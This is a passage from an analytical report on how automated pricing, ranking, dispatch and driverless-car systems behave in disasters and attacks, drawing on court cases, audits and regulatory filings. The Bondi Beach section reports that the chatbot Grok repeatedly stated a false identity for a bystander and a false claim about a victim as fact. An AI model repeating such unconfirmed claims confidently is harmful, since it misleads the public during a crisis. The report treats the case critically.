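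The cap's trigger is a more serious weakness. Hawkins, in *Uber will only cap surge pricing during the blizzard if New York*, reports that in January 2016 Uber would impose the cap only if officials declared a state of emergency or the attorney general said the agreement applied. Officials have several days to decide before a blizzard, but an attack like the one in London could be over before they declare anything. The trigger can also be ambiguous. In December 2014, Uber reportedly charged 3.8 times the normal fare during the biggest storm to hit the San Francisco Bay Area in five years. According to METRO Magazine (2014), a taxi trade group accused the company of breaking its word. But Uber had promised a cap only in disasters and "relevant" states of emergency, and it is unclear whether this storm qualified.

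The New York agreement lasted three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*. In its current description of its emergency policy, Uber says it follows local laws on states of emergency but gives no formula.

### California's 10% limit and the case against Airbnb

California's limit is simpler and much stricter. Once the president, the governor or a local government declares an emergency, sellers of many essentials may not charge more than 10% above their price just before the declaration. *Price Gouging*, from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), lists transportation and housing among these essentials. A $20 ride could rise to $22, compared with $62 in the New York example. The limit normally lasts 30 days for both transportation and housing, but officials can extend it. Violations can bring up to a year in jail and a $10,000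 fine.

Sellers may charge more if they can prove that higher costs for labor or materials caused the increase. A ride-hailing company might argue that extra pay for drivers is a labor cost, although its own formula sets that pay. The earlier price could also be hard to establish. A surge may already be under way when the governor signs the declaration, and riders may have seen different fares even before the surge. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found in 2026 that Uber and Lyft use algorithms to charge different customers very different prices for the same trip.

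Los Angeles is now trying to apply the limit to automated pricing in another industry, home rentals. Wildfires that began on January 7, 2025 destroyed or damaged more than 16,000 structures, and many residents needed somewhere to stay. Airbnb offers hosts a tool called Smart Pricing, which automatically adjusts a property's price as demand changes. According to Claims Journal, the city's complaint alleges that prices rose by more than 10% at "at least two thousand—and possibly more than three thousand" properties between January 7 and 17. The city has since put the number at 2,600 or more.

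Skift's *Airbnb Cracks Down on Price Gouging During LA Fires* (2025) reports that Airbnb blocked hosts in Los Angeles and Ventura counties from raising prices by more than 10%, showing them an error message if they tried. Airbnb announced the limit about a week after the fires began. According to the city, it disabled Smart Pricing in the two counties around January 17, ten days after the fires started.

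Unlike most omitted values, this one would be easy to add to the software, because a legal limit of 1.1 times the earlier price takes a single line of arithmetic. The California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging* says the limit applies to daily rentals on Airbnb. Knowing where to apply the limit is harder. It also covers places outside the disaster area if the emergency increases demand there, so a list of burning neighborhoods would not be enough.

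Airbnb disputes the allegations and argues that hosts set the prices. It also points out that the state's attorney general praised its efforts to inform hosts about the limit, according to the Daily Journal's *LA says Airbnb didn't do enough to halt price-gouging* (2025). In June 2026 Judge Robert Broadbelt refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that even if hosts set the prices, the city's allegations that Airbnb advertised them and charged for the stays were enough for the case to continue (Stempel, *Airbnb Must Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires*, 2026).

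The ruling means that the claims are legally sufficient, not that Airbnb broke the law or that Smart Pricing caused the increases. Some hosts may have raised their prices by hand, and the total of 2,600 does not separate them from those who used the tool. Airbnb's records could settle this. *What Airbnb's LA Fires Price Gouging Lawsuit Means for STR Investors* (Lane, 2026), an article for owners of short-term rentals, reports that in early December 2026 the case was in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence.

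Lane also reports that the judge treated Airbnb's ability to switch off Smart Pricing in emergencies as support for the claim that the company controls prices. Regulators and safety engineers generally want companies to have such a switch. If courts also treat it as evidence of responsibility, companies will have more reason to use the switch promptly but may have less reason to build one in the first place.

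In May 2026 the city recovered full restitution for fire survivors from another company, Blueground, which rents out furnished homes, plus $1.2 million for the city and county, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Recovers Full Restitution for Fire Survivors* (2026). In April, two state senate committees approved a bill to clarify and strengthen the statute, according to the City Attorney's *Public Report Re: Price Gouging* (2026). By then Los Angeles County had repeatedly extended the price protections, most recently to May 28, 2026, more than 16 months after the fires began.

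### Whether high emergency prices are a failure

Leff, a travel blogger, defends surge pricing by arguing that it produces rides that would not otherwise exist. The app discloses the price in advance, and riders can refuse it. He also argues that a cap strands people who would gladly have paid. Defenders can add that it seems strange to blame a driver who offers an expensive ride more than all the drivers who stay home.

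This argument works only if the higher price brings out more drivers. 4brad's *Uber starts to improve their surge pricing public relations* contrasts rides with generators during a storm, when stores have a limited number to sell. A higher fare can bring in drivers from outside the area, so a price cap may reduce the supply of rides but not of generators. But if the police have closed the roads, or drivers are too frightened to come, the supply of rides is nearly fixed too, and a cap deprives few people of a ride.

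Hall and colleagues add that surge pricing gives scarce rides to the people who value them most. They judge the outcome by total surplus, the sum of riders' and drivers' gains measured in money. But what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need. For example, two people might want the only car near an attack. A banker would pay $100 to avoid a 20-minute walk, while a cleaner with an injured ankle has only $40. Surge pricing gives the car to the banker, which is efficient by this measure but hard to see as the right result.

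A flat fare would not reliably help the cleaner either, because the car would go to whoever requested it first. The 4brad post questions why so many people prefer this. One answer is that speed and luck at least give someone with little money a chance. A company could try to improve on both methods by prioritizing trips out of the danger zone, though it would first need to know where the zone was.

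The rider's consent also carries less weight in an emergency. After a concert, a rider can wait for a high fare to fall, but waiting near a gunman may be dangerous. Defenders can reply that the attacker created the danger and the driver is offering a way out. That is a reasonable defense of an individual driver, but it is less convincing for a company that sets fares across an entire city and can plan for emergencies in advance.

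A separate complaint is that Uber profits from emergencies. In a critique of Uber's prices after Sandy, Fortune (2012) doubted that the company had set out to profit from the storm, but said that people in distress wanted empathy more than data. Uber does earn more when fares rise, though. At the 20% commission it described in 2014, it would keep $12.40 of a $62 emergency fare, compared with $4 of a $20 fare. The company promised to donate its commission on surge trips during disasters to the American Red Cross. This answers the complaint about profit but does not lower the rider's fare.

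Paying drivers more while charging riders the normal fare, as Uber did after Sandy, deals with more of the objections. It keeps the incentive to drive without allocating rides by wealth, although people may have to wait longer. Someone still has to cover the cost, and Uber said it could not do so indefinitely "without breaking the bank", but an attack may disrupt a city for only a few hours. The case for suspending surge prices is strongest in those hours, when drivers have had little time to respond and riders have few alternatives. If a storm shuts down public transportation for a week, drivers have more time to respond to higher fares, so the case for allowing some increase is stronger.

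## Incident reports and audits of content ranking after attacks

During an attack, many people turn to a social network or search engine to find out what is happening, and software decides what they see first. If the software ranks posts by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies, its objective leaves out whether a post is true. This causes less trouble on subjects that reporters have already covered well, but in the first hours of an attack there may be almost no reliable reports to show.

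### Why rumors rise first

Searches and posts about an attack multiply within minutes, while the police are still securing the scene and reporters are waiting for them to confirm names. Researchers call this kind of shortage of reliable information a data void, and anyone willing to guess can fill it immediately. Replies are ordinarily a fair sign that a post interested someone, but after an attack people also reply because they are frightened or angry, or to correct a mistake. A formula that counts replies treats them all alike.

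The ranking code that Twitter, now X, published in March 2023 shows how this can affect a score. Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical study of X's recommendations, lists the weight the code gave to each possible user action. The table below uses those weights with invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight | Police statement | False rumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 3% |
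| Repost | 1 | 2% | 3% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Reply that the author then answers | 75 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.11** | **0.78** |

The rumor scores seven times as high, mostly because of the replies. If its author pays for a Premium subscription, the score roughly doubles for users who do not follow that author. The penalty for reports is large enough to reverse the order. If the model predicted that 0.25% of viewers would report the rumor, its score would fall to about 0.04. But people who believe a rumor have little reason to report it, and Amnesty International argues that reports usually take effect only after a post has spread widely.

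The weights alone make the preference for arguments look stronger than it is. A reply has 27 times the weight of a like, but people reply to posts much less often than they like them, and according to X's notes on the code, the company originally set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to an average score. A post will still rise if it attracts unusually many replies relative to its likes, as a shocking rumor is likely to do.

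### Las Vegas, October 2017

On October 1, 2017, a gunman fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas. The police soon announced that a woman who had been living with him was a person of interest. According to KQED, someone on a far-right message board then wrongly identified her ex-husband as the shooter. His Facebook page suggested that he was a liberal, and the board's users spread the story. His name kept appearing in tweets for hours after the police had identified the real gunman. Google promoted a thread about him from the website 4chan as a top story when people searched for him.

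After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, Facebook spread false reports through pages it had set up for emergencies. Its Safety Check feature lets people near a disaster tell friends they are safe, but the Las Vegas page also displayed a post from a site called Alt-Right News. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook's Crisis Response hub promoted an article from Gateway Pundit, another right-wing site, that named the wrong man as the gunman. Fox Business' *Google, Facebook Tackle Misinformation in Wake of Las Vegas Shooting* reported that some users saw posts in the Trending Topics section from the Russian outlet Sputnik that falsely linked the suspect to a terrorist group.

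A data void is a more likely cause of Google's error than engagement. Hardly anyone would have searched for the man before that morning, so a thread that repeated his name may have been one of the few recent pages that matched. Removing engagement from the formula would not have produced more matching pages. Los Angeles Times' *Facebook and Google pledged to stop fake news* (2017) originally stated that Google's algorithms favor the stories with the most shares and comments, but the newspaper later withdrew this.

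Google said its software replaced the 4chan thread "within hours", and it promised further improvements. About five weeks later, YouTube, which Google's parent company owns, faced questions about its search results after a mass shooting in Texas. YouTube told Fortune (2017) that it had begun to promote verified news sources during major events, under "Breaking News" on its homepage and "Top News" in search results. It was also changing how search ranked videos during breaking news. Facebook closed its Trending section in 2018, saying users found it less and less useful.

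### X after the Southport murders

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England. Users of X and other networks quickly claimed the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and circulated an invented name for him. The police said the suspect was born in Britain and the name was wrong, but riots followed in several towns. Rioters attacked a mosque and tried to burn buildings that housed asylum seekers.

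Amnesty International used X's published code and the view counts that X displays. It cites an estimate that posts speculating about the attacker's origins had 27 million views within 24 hours. The name invented for the attacker appeared among X's trending topics. Amnesty also examined 292 posts and reposts from August 3 to 8 by Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist whom Twitter had banned and X had reinstated. About 15% of them had more than a million views each, although he had 900,000 followers. Another user, Lucy Connolly, had fewer than 9,000 followers, but her call to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers had 310,000 views.

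Amnesty concludes that X's ranking played a central role, and it treats the gap between views and followers as a sign of this. The gap is weak evidence of cause, because one repost by a large account can bring a message to hundreds of thousands of people even in a chronological feed, and X may count the same person more than once. Amnesty acknowledges that resharing and the general rush to social media could explain part of the reach. It also had to rely on code from 16 months before the riots, without the trained model or the filters that X applied. X has since published newer code, but that does not show how the feed worked in August 2024.

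Better evidence of ranking's effects comes from ordinary periods. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for several hundred American users in early 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents. Because the study compared two feeds for the same user, it isolates the effect of ranking on what that user sees. However, it does not show what people would have shared without ranking, because they chose what to write and repost after seeing ranked feeds.

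X could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how many views of each post came from recommendations, from reposts by followed accounts and from searches. Even with those figures, an audit of ranking would not show that the posts caused violence. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, concluded in October 2024 that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the disorder. That conclusion could be true even if the posts would have spread almost as far in a chronological feed.

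Amnesty also asked whether X had reduced the reach of the false name or activated any emergency plan. X did not reply.

### Chatbots and feeds after Bondi Beach

Two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney on December 14, 2025. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrested a gun from one of them. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) traces a false name for him, Edward Crabtree, to an article on a website created on the day of the attack.

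Grok, the chatbot built into X, repeated the name. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that researchers found Grok repeatedly misidentified Ahmed and falsely claimed that one victim had staged his injuries. According to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, Grok's answers gradually improved after users corrected it, but it still sometimes credited Crabtree. The magazine received the reply "Legacy Media Lies" when it asked Grok's developer, xAI, for an explanation.

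A chatbot can make a data void more misleading. A search engine that finds one dubious article shows where it came from, which may make readers cautious, whereas a chatbot may state the same claim confidently as fact. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can repeat the claim without anyone sharing the article first. But journalists and researchers collected these errors from individual conversations, so the examples cannot show how often Grok was wrong or how many people believed it.

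The evidence on feeds after Bondi is thinner. *Fake quotes fuel Bondi Beach attack disinformation* (Elmas, 2025) describes Facebook pages run from Vietnam that posted false stories about the attack several times a day, with AI-generated articles and invented quotations from politicians. The posts received thousands of views, shares and likes, compared with the millions at Southport. It is unclear from these counts whether Facebook recommended the posts or the pages' followers passed them on.

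### Emergency modes

Platforms have developed temporary settings for such periods. Some promote authoritative sources, as YouTube does with its news panels, which fill the data void with material from outlets the company has already approved. This works only once those outlets have something to report. A platform can also limit resharing, for instance by capping how many chats a user can forward a message to. This slows the spread of every post, so nobody has to judge which are true. "Break-glass" measures are stronger, broader changes that a company prepares in advance and intends to reverse. Around the 2020 US election, for example, Facebook reduced the reach of posts that its software flagged as likely to break its rules, before anyone had confirmed that they did.

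There is little published evidence on how well these measures work in an attack. The most relevant experiment is reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023). Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to remove reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for three months around the same election. Those users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about the news. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. The random assignment makes this strong evidence about exposure, but the experiment does not show what would happen if a platform limited everyone's resharing for six hours during an attack, when reshared posts might spread a false name that sends a crowd to a mosque or a true warning that keeps people away from a gunman.

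An emergency mode can also create a rumor. On December 27, 2016, a protester threw firecrackers at a government building in Bangkok, and Facebook activated Safety Check for an explosion in the city. The page linked to an article that included video of a deadly 2015 bombing at a Bangkok shrine. Facebook withdrew the alert after about an hour. The company said it relied on an outside firm to confirm an incident and then on users to mark themselves safe and tell their friends. The firecrackers had made a real bang for the firm to confirm. Relying on users was poor protection against a false alarm, because each person who marked themselves safe gave friends another reason to think that something terrible had happened. Real attacks are so rare that even a good detector can produce more false alarms than true ones.

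### The European and British crisis rules

Article 36 is one of two provisions for crises in the EU's Digital Services Act. It covers the largest platforms and search engines, which Peers (2026) defines in *Digital Services Act* as those that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these search engines in August 2026, so Article 36 now covers at least one chatbot.

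Article 36 defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, the Commission can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. It can then order a company to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat and to take "specific, effective and proportionate measures" against any such contribution. The company chooses the measures and reports on them. An order lasts up to three months. This procedure might suit a war or a pandemic, but it could hardly finish within the first hours of an attack. An attack in one city also might not threaten a significant part of the EU.

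Article 48 is voluntary and lets companies start preparing earlier. The Commission can, on the board's recommendation, invite them to draw up and test crisis protocols. These may include displaying official information prominently and naming a contact person for emergencies.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used Article 36. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, it issued *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425*, which asked member states to coordinate their responses. The full enforcement system, including the board, took over only in February 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the timetable. In November 2025 the Commission was still preparing an "incidents and crisis protocol" with the board, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

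Ofcom started work on Britain's rules in October 2024, prompted by the Southport attack, and published its decision, *Crisis response protocol* (2026), on June 9, 2026. The rules still needed to go through Parliament at that point. They apply to large services with at least a medium risk of certain harms, such as terrorism, hate and threats, and to services of any size with a high risk of them. Companies do not have to follow the rules, but those that do count as meeting the related legal duties.

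Each company decides when a crisis has begun, using indicators it chose in advance, such as police information, news reports or a jump in complaints. A crisis must involve a serious threat to public safety in the UK and a significant increase in illegal content, or content harmful to children, that is highly likely to have caused the threat or resulted from it. When a crisis begins, the company should deploy a senior response team, and large companies should also open a direct line to the police. When the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first, the company should record what it did and whether its crisis plan worked. Ofcom estimates that preparing the plan would cost a large service between £4,600 and £10,900.

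The protocol's scope is narrow. Ofcom suggests measures such as moving moderators to the crisis and searching trending posts for illegal material, but none of its examples involve changing how a feed ranks posts or limiting resharing. The protocol covers misinformation only if it is illegal or harmful to children under the law, and a post naming the wrong person as an attacker may be neither. The fact-checking charity Full Fact told Ofcom that the underlying legislation limits the protocol's effectiveness. Ofcom's response to such criticism was that broader rules would exceed its powers. Ofcom also left out search engines, citing limited evidence that they amplify such content in a crisis, so the rules would not cover a case like Google's promotion of the 4chan thread.

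### Censorship, mistakes and who decides

A system that suppresses rumors will sometimes suppress true reports, especially early on, when witnesses may know more than officials. Ofcom acknowledges that companies might put speed before accuracy and remove lawful political, religious or journalistic posts, but it considers that "a higher risk of false positives is likely to be proportionate" because crises are rare and the possible harm is serious. This argument is more convincing for brief, reversible measures. A post that a platform demotes for two hours can regain its audience if it turns out to be true, but a witness's deleted video may be lost when people most need it.

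Favoring official sources does not remove the problem either. The Las Vegas rumor grew out of an accurate police announcement about the woman, and at Southport an accurate police correction did not stop the riots. A platform still has to put something at the top of the page, and it makes a judgment about quality whether it chooses a slow but careful source or whatever attracts the most replies.

Some respondents to Ofcom feared that the government would gain the power to declare a crisis and silence critics. Ofcom answered that companies alone decide whether there is a crisis, and that they should only consider a ministerial notice. This limits state censorship, but it leaves the decision to businesses that profit from engagement. X's moderators, or its software, initially found that Connolly's post broke no rules. Requiring companies to publish their post-crisis reviews would let outsiders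 check such decisions, but Ofcom only requires companies to keep the reviews and provide them on request.

French politicians considered a much blunter measure in October 2026, during violent unrest in several cities. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, called for a "temporary targeted block" on social networks, which RTL's *Couper les réseaux sociaux pour empêcher les violences* (2026) describes as technically possible but tightly restricted by French and European law. *Violences urbaines* (Rees, 2026) reports that the digital minister instead questioned the companies about calls to violence, and that they gave data to the police. The European Commission said that peaceful protest needed protection and that policing was France's responsibility, according to EconoTimes' *EU Defends Peaceful Protest in France, Urges Platforms to Curb Incitement* (2026). Later that month the government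 reportedly asked phone operators about blocking the networks before another weekend of protests, but The Rio Times' *France Weighed Cutting Social Media Access* (2026) reports that they cut nothing. A block would have stopped calls to violence on those networks, but also any warnings residents were posting about which streets to avoid.

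## Operating records of delivery and forecasting systems in disasters

Delivery companies use software to predict what will happen and to direct workers. In a disaster, a bad prediction may leave a customer without toilet paper. Bad instructions can be more dangerous because they can keep a driver on the road as a tornado approaches.

### Grocery predictions in the spring of 2020

Instacart is a North American company whose workers, called shoppers, collect groceries from stores and deliver them. It cannot reserve products on the shelves, so a machine-learning model estimates how likely a shopper is to find each one. These estimates determine which products the app offers and when it suggests a replacement. Shoppers mark each item as found or not found, and the model learns from these records.

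In mid-March 2020, customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitizer, eggs and other staples. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a metric Instacart used to check its availability predictions fell from 93% to 61%. Orders also rose 500% over the previous year, according to Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*.

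This was a concept shift, because the correct prediction from the same record had changed. A shelf that had held toilet paper on every visit for a month could be empty by noon. But some of the fall in the metric may reflect emptier stores. Vanian describes the metric both as how many items shoppers found and as the share of correct predictions, and shoppers would have found fewer items even with a perfect model.

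Instacart cut the model's training data from several weeks to at most ten days. If the earlier period was six weeks, then ten days after the panic buying began, only 10 of its 42 days, or 24%, would reflect the new conditions, compared with all of a ten-day period. The disadvantage is a smaller sample, which matters most for products that few people order. Instacart also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and its engineers adjusted the settings that affect the model's accuracy.

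By early June the metric had recovered to about 85%. The changes probably helped, but panic buying may also have eased by then, so the figures don't show how much of the recovery came from retraining.

Even a retrained model adapts slowly to an abrupt change, because it needs many new observations. In a later account, Instacart describes a faster remedy, changing the threshold for offering a product. Suppose the app offers every product with a predicted chance of at least 70% of being in stock, but shoppers now find products with a 70% prediction only half the time. Raising the threshold to 90% removes the doubtful products at once, without retraining. Customers no longer see some products that are in stock, but shoppers spend less time looking for missing ones. Instacart can set different thresholds for each retailer, location and type of product.

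Instacart reported that cancellations caused by missing items rose again during floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula. A higher availability threshold can help with empty shelves in both cases. But in a flood the shopper may also have to drive through deep water, which no threshold can prevent.

### The Edwardsville tornado

On the evening of December 10, 2021, a tornado hit an Amazon delivery station in Edwardsville, Illinois, and killed six workers. The drivers who used the station worked for small contractors, which took directions from Amazon.

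Bloomberg News' *Amazon driver texts reveal chaos as Illinois tornado bore down* (2021) published messages between a driver and her dispatcher at one of these contractors. She worked from a station across the highway from the one that collapsed, but was about 30 miles away at the time and survived. Four other drivers, who were in the collapsed station when the tornado hit, later sued Amazon and the companies that designed and built it. Their allegations appear in Ben Crump Law's *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint* (2022).

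| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6:17 p.m. | The National Weather Service posts alerts covering the Edwardsville area | Ben Crump Law |
| 6:32 p.m. | A message in Amazon's app asks driver Deontae Yancey to help finish a colleague's deliveries; he refuses because of the storm | Ben Crump Law |
| 7:08 p.m. | The other driver tells her dispatcher that her radio has been going off; the dispatcher tells her to keep driving | Bloomberg News |
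| 7:40 p.m. | She reports tornado alarms; the dispatcher tells her to keep delivering and wait for word from Amazon | Bloomberg News |
| 8:06 p.m. | The National Weather Service tells people in the Edwardsville area to take shelter immediately | Ben Crump Law |
| 8:28 p.m. | The tornado touches down and moves toward the delivery station | Bloomberg News |

After the 7:40 message, the driver said she would head back for her own safety, because staying out meant turning "this van into a casket". The dispatcher replied that returning would count as refusing her route and that she would have no job in the morning. "The sirens are just a warning," the dispatcher added. The dispatcher later passed on an instruction from Amazon to shelter in place.

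Driving back would also have been dangerous. The wind had broken a door at the driver's own station, and the tornado was about to destroy the one across the highway. Federal guidance for people caught outdoors is to find a basement or a sturdy building. The dispatcher therefore had good reason to discourage a 30-mile drive, but no good reason to keep the driver delivering. Amazon said the dispatcher should have told her to seek shelter as soon as she reported sirens, and should never have threatened her job.

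### What people decided and what the targets did

People gave all of these instructions. The dispatcher told the driver to continue, and a named person sent Yancey the request through the app. According to St. Louis Public Radio's *Amazon faces two new lawsuits over deadly tornado at Edwardsville warehouse* (2022), two of the drivers who sued allege that they wanted to leave before the storm hit and were threatened with firing. Those threats were not a safety measure, although keeping people off the roads may have been sensible by then.

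Amazon's software and delivery targets may have influenced what those people thought they could allow. The complaint alleges that a system called Cortex tracked each driver's speed, delivery rate and progress against a schedule, and that Amazon emailed the results to the contractors every day. In such data, a driver who stops for a siren and one who gives up early look much the same unless someone records the reason. Drivers had to explain every package they brought back. The complaint says Amazon routinely threatened them with suspension or termination if they did not go out again to attempt the remaining deliveries. The day before the tornado, a dispatch manager announced a $20 gift card for drivers who delivered 200 extra packages a day.

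The complaint also says that Amazon had called drivers back before the end of their shifts on other days, so it had a way to stop deliveries. The dispatcher apparently felt unable to call the driver back without Amazon's permission, so the driver had to keep delivering until Amazon answered. If the standing rule had been to stop and shelter at the first siren, neither of them would have needed to wait for Amazon.

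The tracking and the targets do not explain why the building collapsed or why people died where they did. Of the 46 people inside, 39 sheltered at the north end, which was nearly undamaged. The US Department of Labor found that five of the six dead were delivery contractors who had sheltered in a bathroom on the south side. The sixth was a contractor who worked at the station. The drivers' complaint cites a fire district report that found no welds or bolts at the base of the failed columns.

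The department's safety agency, OSHA, concluded that Amazon's storm procedures met minimal federal guidelines. OSHA had no standard specifically requiring a severe-weather plan. It recommended drills for all employees, a site-specific plan and clearly identified alarms, and urged three contractors to review their procedures for drivers. None of its recommendations concerned delivery targets. According to WMBD Radio, Amazon replied that its team "did the right thing" by moving people to shelter as soon as the warning came, and that it had already begun extra drills.

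Instacart could spend weeks repairing its model because an error usually meant a missing item or a canceled order. Near Edwardsville, the tornado hit 80 minutes after the driver's first message and 22 minutes after the order to take shelter, which was too little time to collect new data and retrain a dispatch system.

More time would not necessarily help, because a delivery company's ordinary records may not show which deliveries were too dangerous to make. Instacart's model received a correction whenever a carton of eggs was missing, but a package that arrives during a tornado warning counts as a successful delivery. The performance figures get worse only if the driver stops or gets hurt. Training on such records could even teach a system to favor drivers who ignore tornado sirens.

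### Extra pay in extreme heat

In the summer of 2025 the delivery company Glovo introduced a bonus in Italy that rose with the temperature. L'Unione Sarda's *"Hot bonus", Glovo backtracks* gives the rates as 2% between 32 and 36°C, 4% between 36 and 40°C, and 8% above 40°C, but BHRRC's *Glovo pauses heat bonuses for Italian food delivery workers after backlash* gives 6% for the middle range.

Glovo described the bonus as compensation that would help riders buy water, sunscreen and rehydration salts. Unions answered that the bonus encouraged riders to take risks and that work should stop in such heat. Glovo suspended the scheme on July 3 (Pollina, 2025, *Italy*). A judge later ordered the company to hold immediate talks with a union safety representative about the risks of heatwaves, according to BHRRC's *Italy court orders Glovo to negotiate with unions*.

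The unions were right that pay rose with danger, but the bonus was worth only a few cents per delivery, and most riders already had a stronger reason to keep working. eNCA's *'You have to work'* (June 2026) reported that riders in Rome often worked ten-hour shifts to earn 30 to 70 euros, depending on the orders. A rider who earns 50 euros evenly over ten hours would lose 20 euros by stopping for the four hottest hours, while an 8% bonus for working through them would add just 1.60 euros. Removing the bonus therefore does little to make a break affordable.

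Pay can also rise with danger without anyone intending it. A formula like DoorDash's uses extra pay to speed up deliveries, so if a storm kept couriers at home and slowed deliveries, it could raise what couriers earn, much as surge pricing does for ride-hail drivers.

It is less clear whether couriers on these apps also get lower ratings or fewer offers if they refuse an order in dangerous weather. The threats at Edwardsville came from dispatchers and warehouse officials, not from an app's rating system. A platform could find out by comparing the offers couriers received before and after they turned down orders during a storm or heatwave.

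Couriers may also have to prove that the danger exists. In ElHuffPost's *Carlos Correa, repartidor de Glovo en Madrid* (2026), a courier says he has to send the company screenshots to show that it is 38°C. The union UGT has complained to labor inspectors that Glovo lacks effective measures against extreme temperatures. Glovo could itself check the temperature at a courier's location, as it must have done to pay its Italian bonus.

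### When platforms stop deliveries

On July 8, 2026, Uber Eats and Deliveroo announced that they would suspend deliveries from 2 to 6 p.m. in any French department under a red heat alert, the highest level. Lecourrier.vn's *Uber Eats et Deliveroo suspendront les livraisons* (2026) reports that the labor minister had asked them to protect workers. eNCA's *Uber Eats, Deliveroo say they will give French drivers a break* (2026) reports that the rule had not yet applied anywhere, despite high temperatures. An official alert gives everyone the same clear trigger, but it doesn't protect workers on dangerous days that fall just short of the red level.

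On the same day, Barcelona was under a red heat alert from noon to 6 p.m., and Glovo's couriers kept working. Temperatures reached 40°C, according to Público's *Inspecció de Treball abre un expediente sancionador a Glovo* (2026). Catalan News' *Labor Inspectorate proposes fine for Glovo for keeping couriers on streets* (2026) reports that the labor inspectorate considers keeping the couriers working a serious offense. The union CGT submitted Glovo's bad-weather protocol as evidence. Under that protocol, the company should have temporarily suspended the service at the maximum alert level. The fine could reach 49,180 euros, according to Qué!'s *Las claves del expediente a Glovo* (2026). Glovo declined to comment because it had not yet received notice of the sanction.

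If the union has described the protocol correctly, Glovo had already decided when to stop deliveries but did not follow its own rule. A company can reduce this risk by connecting official alerts to its dispatch software, so that the software stops offering orders in the affected area unless a manager overrides it. It is unclear whether Glovo had such a connection, or whether someone decided to keep the service running.

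SigmaLive's *Η Bolt αναστέλλει προσωρινά τις διανομές με δίκυκλα λόγω καύσωνα* (2026) reports that Bolt temporarily stopped deliveries by two-wheeled vehicles in Cyprus during a heatwave in July 2026. This protects the most exposed couriers and leaves cars available. Milan went further and required platforms to stop or sharply reduce deliveries in the hottest hours, according to Noviny.sk's *Mesto zakázalo donášku jedla počas horúčav. Kuriéri môžu prísť o časť výplaty* (2026). One advantage of a citywide rule is that couriers cannot simply switch to an app that is still running.

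But couriers paid only per delivery lose part of their income during a suspension. Riders in Milan and Bologna called a strike for July 15, 2026, to demand a ban on work in the hottest hours with no loss of pay, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Delivery riders' strike in Milan and Bologna* (2026). The union Nidil-Cgil wanted the companies to set aside money to maintain riders' income during suspensions. This would remove most of the financial pressure to work through the heat, but it would also make each suspension more expensive for the company. Companies may then be slower to suspend deliveries voluntarily, which would make an official trigger more important.

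Rules for rain are at an earlier stage than rules for heat. In November 2026, Catalonia's labor inspectorate demanded that Glovo, Uber Eats and Amazon provide their protocols for protecting workers in heavy rain, according to Barna News' *Labour probes delivery firms' rain safety rules* (2026). Rules for rain are harder to write because the danger depends on the street as well as the forecast. A courier may be safe on a hill while an underpass a few blocks away floods.

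Stopping deliveries can also harm customers. In March 2020, when people were staying at home, Instacart's data looked extremely abnormal, and a rule that halted deliveries whenever the data looked strange would have kept groceries from people who needed them. The risk of infection was a reason to change how shoppers worked, whereas a tornado siren is a reason for them to stop at once.

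## Regulatory filings on the robotaxis that stalled in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes across the affected area. A driverless car that stops in the road may keep its passenger safe, but it may also endanger someone waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it.

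The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in driverless cars, asked what had happened. Waymo (2026) answered in a filing on January 30. The city responded two weeks later with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the police, fire and emergency management departments. The filings are much more detailed than the first press reports, but neither side was neutral, since Waymo was arguing that the blackout called for no new rules and the city wanted several.

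### The afternoon and evening of December 20

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote staff and waits for their answer before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

In the timeline below, the entries about Waymo's operations come from the company, and those about emergency crews and public complaints come from the city.

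| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Traffic signals begin to go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
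| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about that car |
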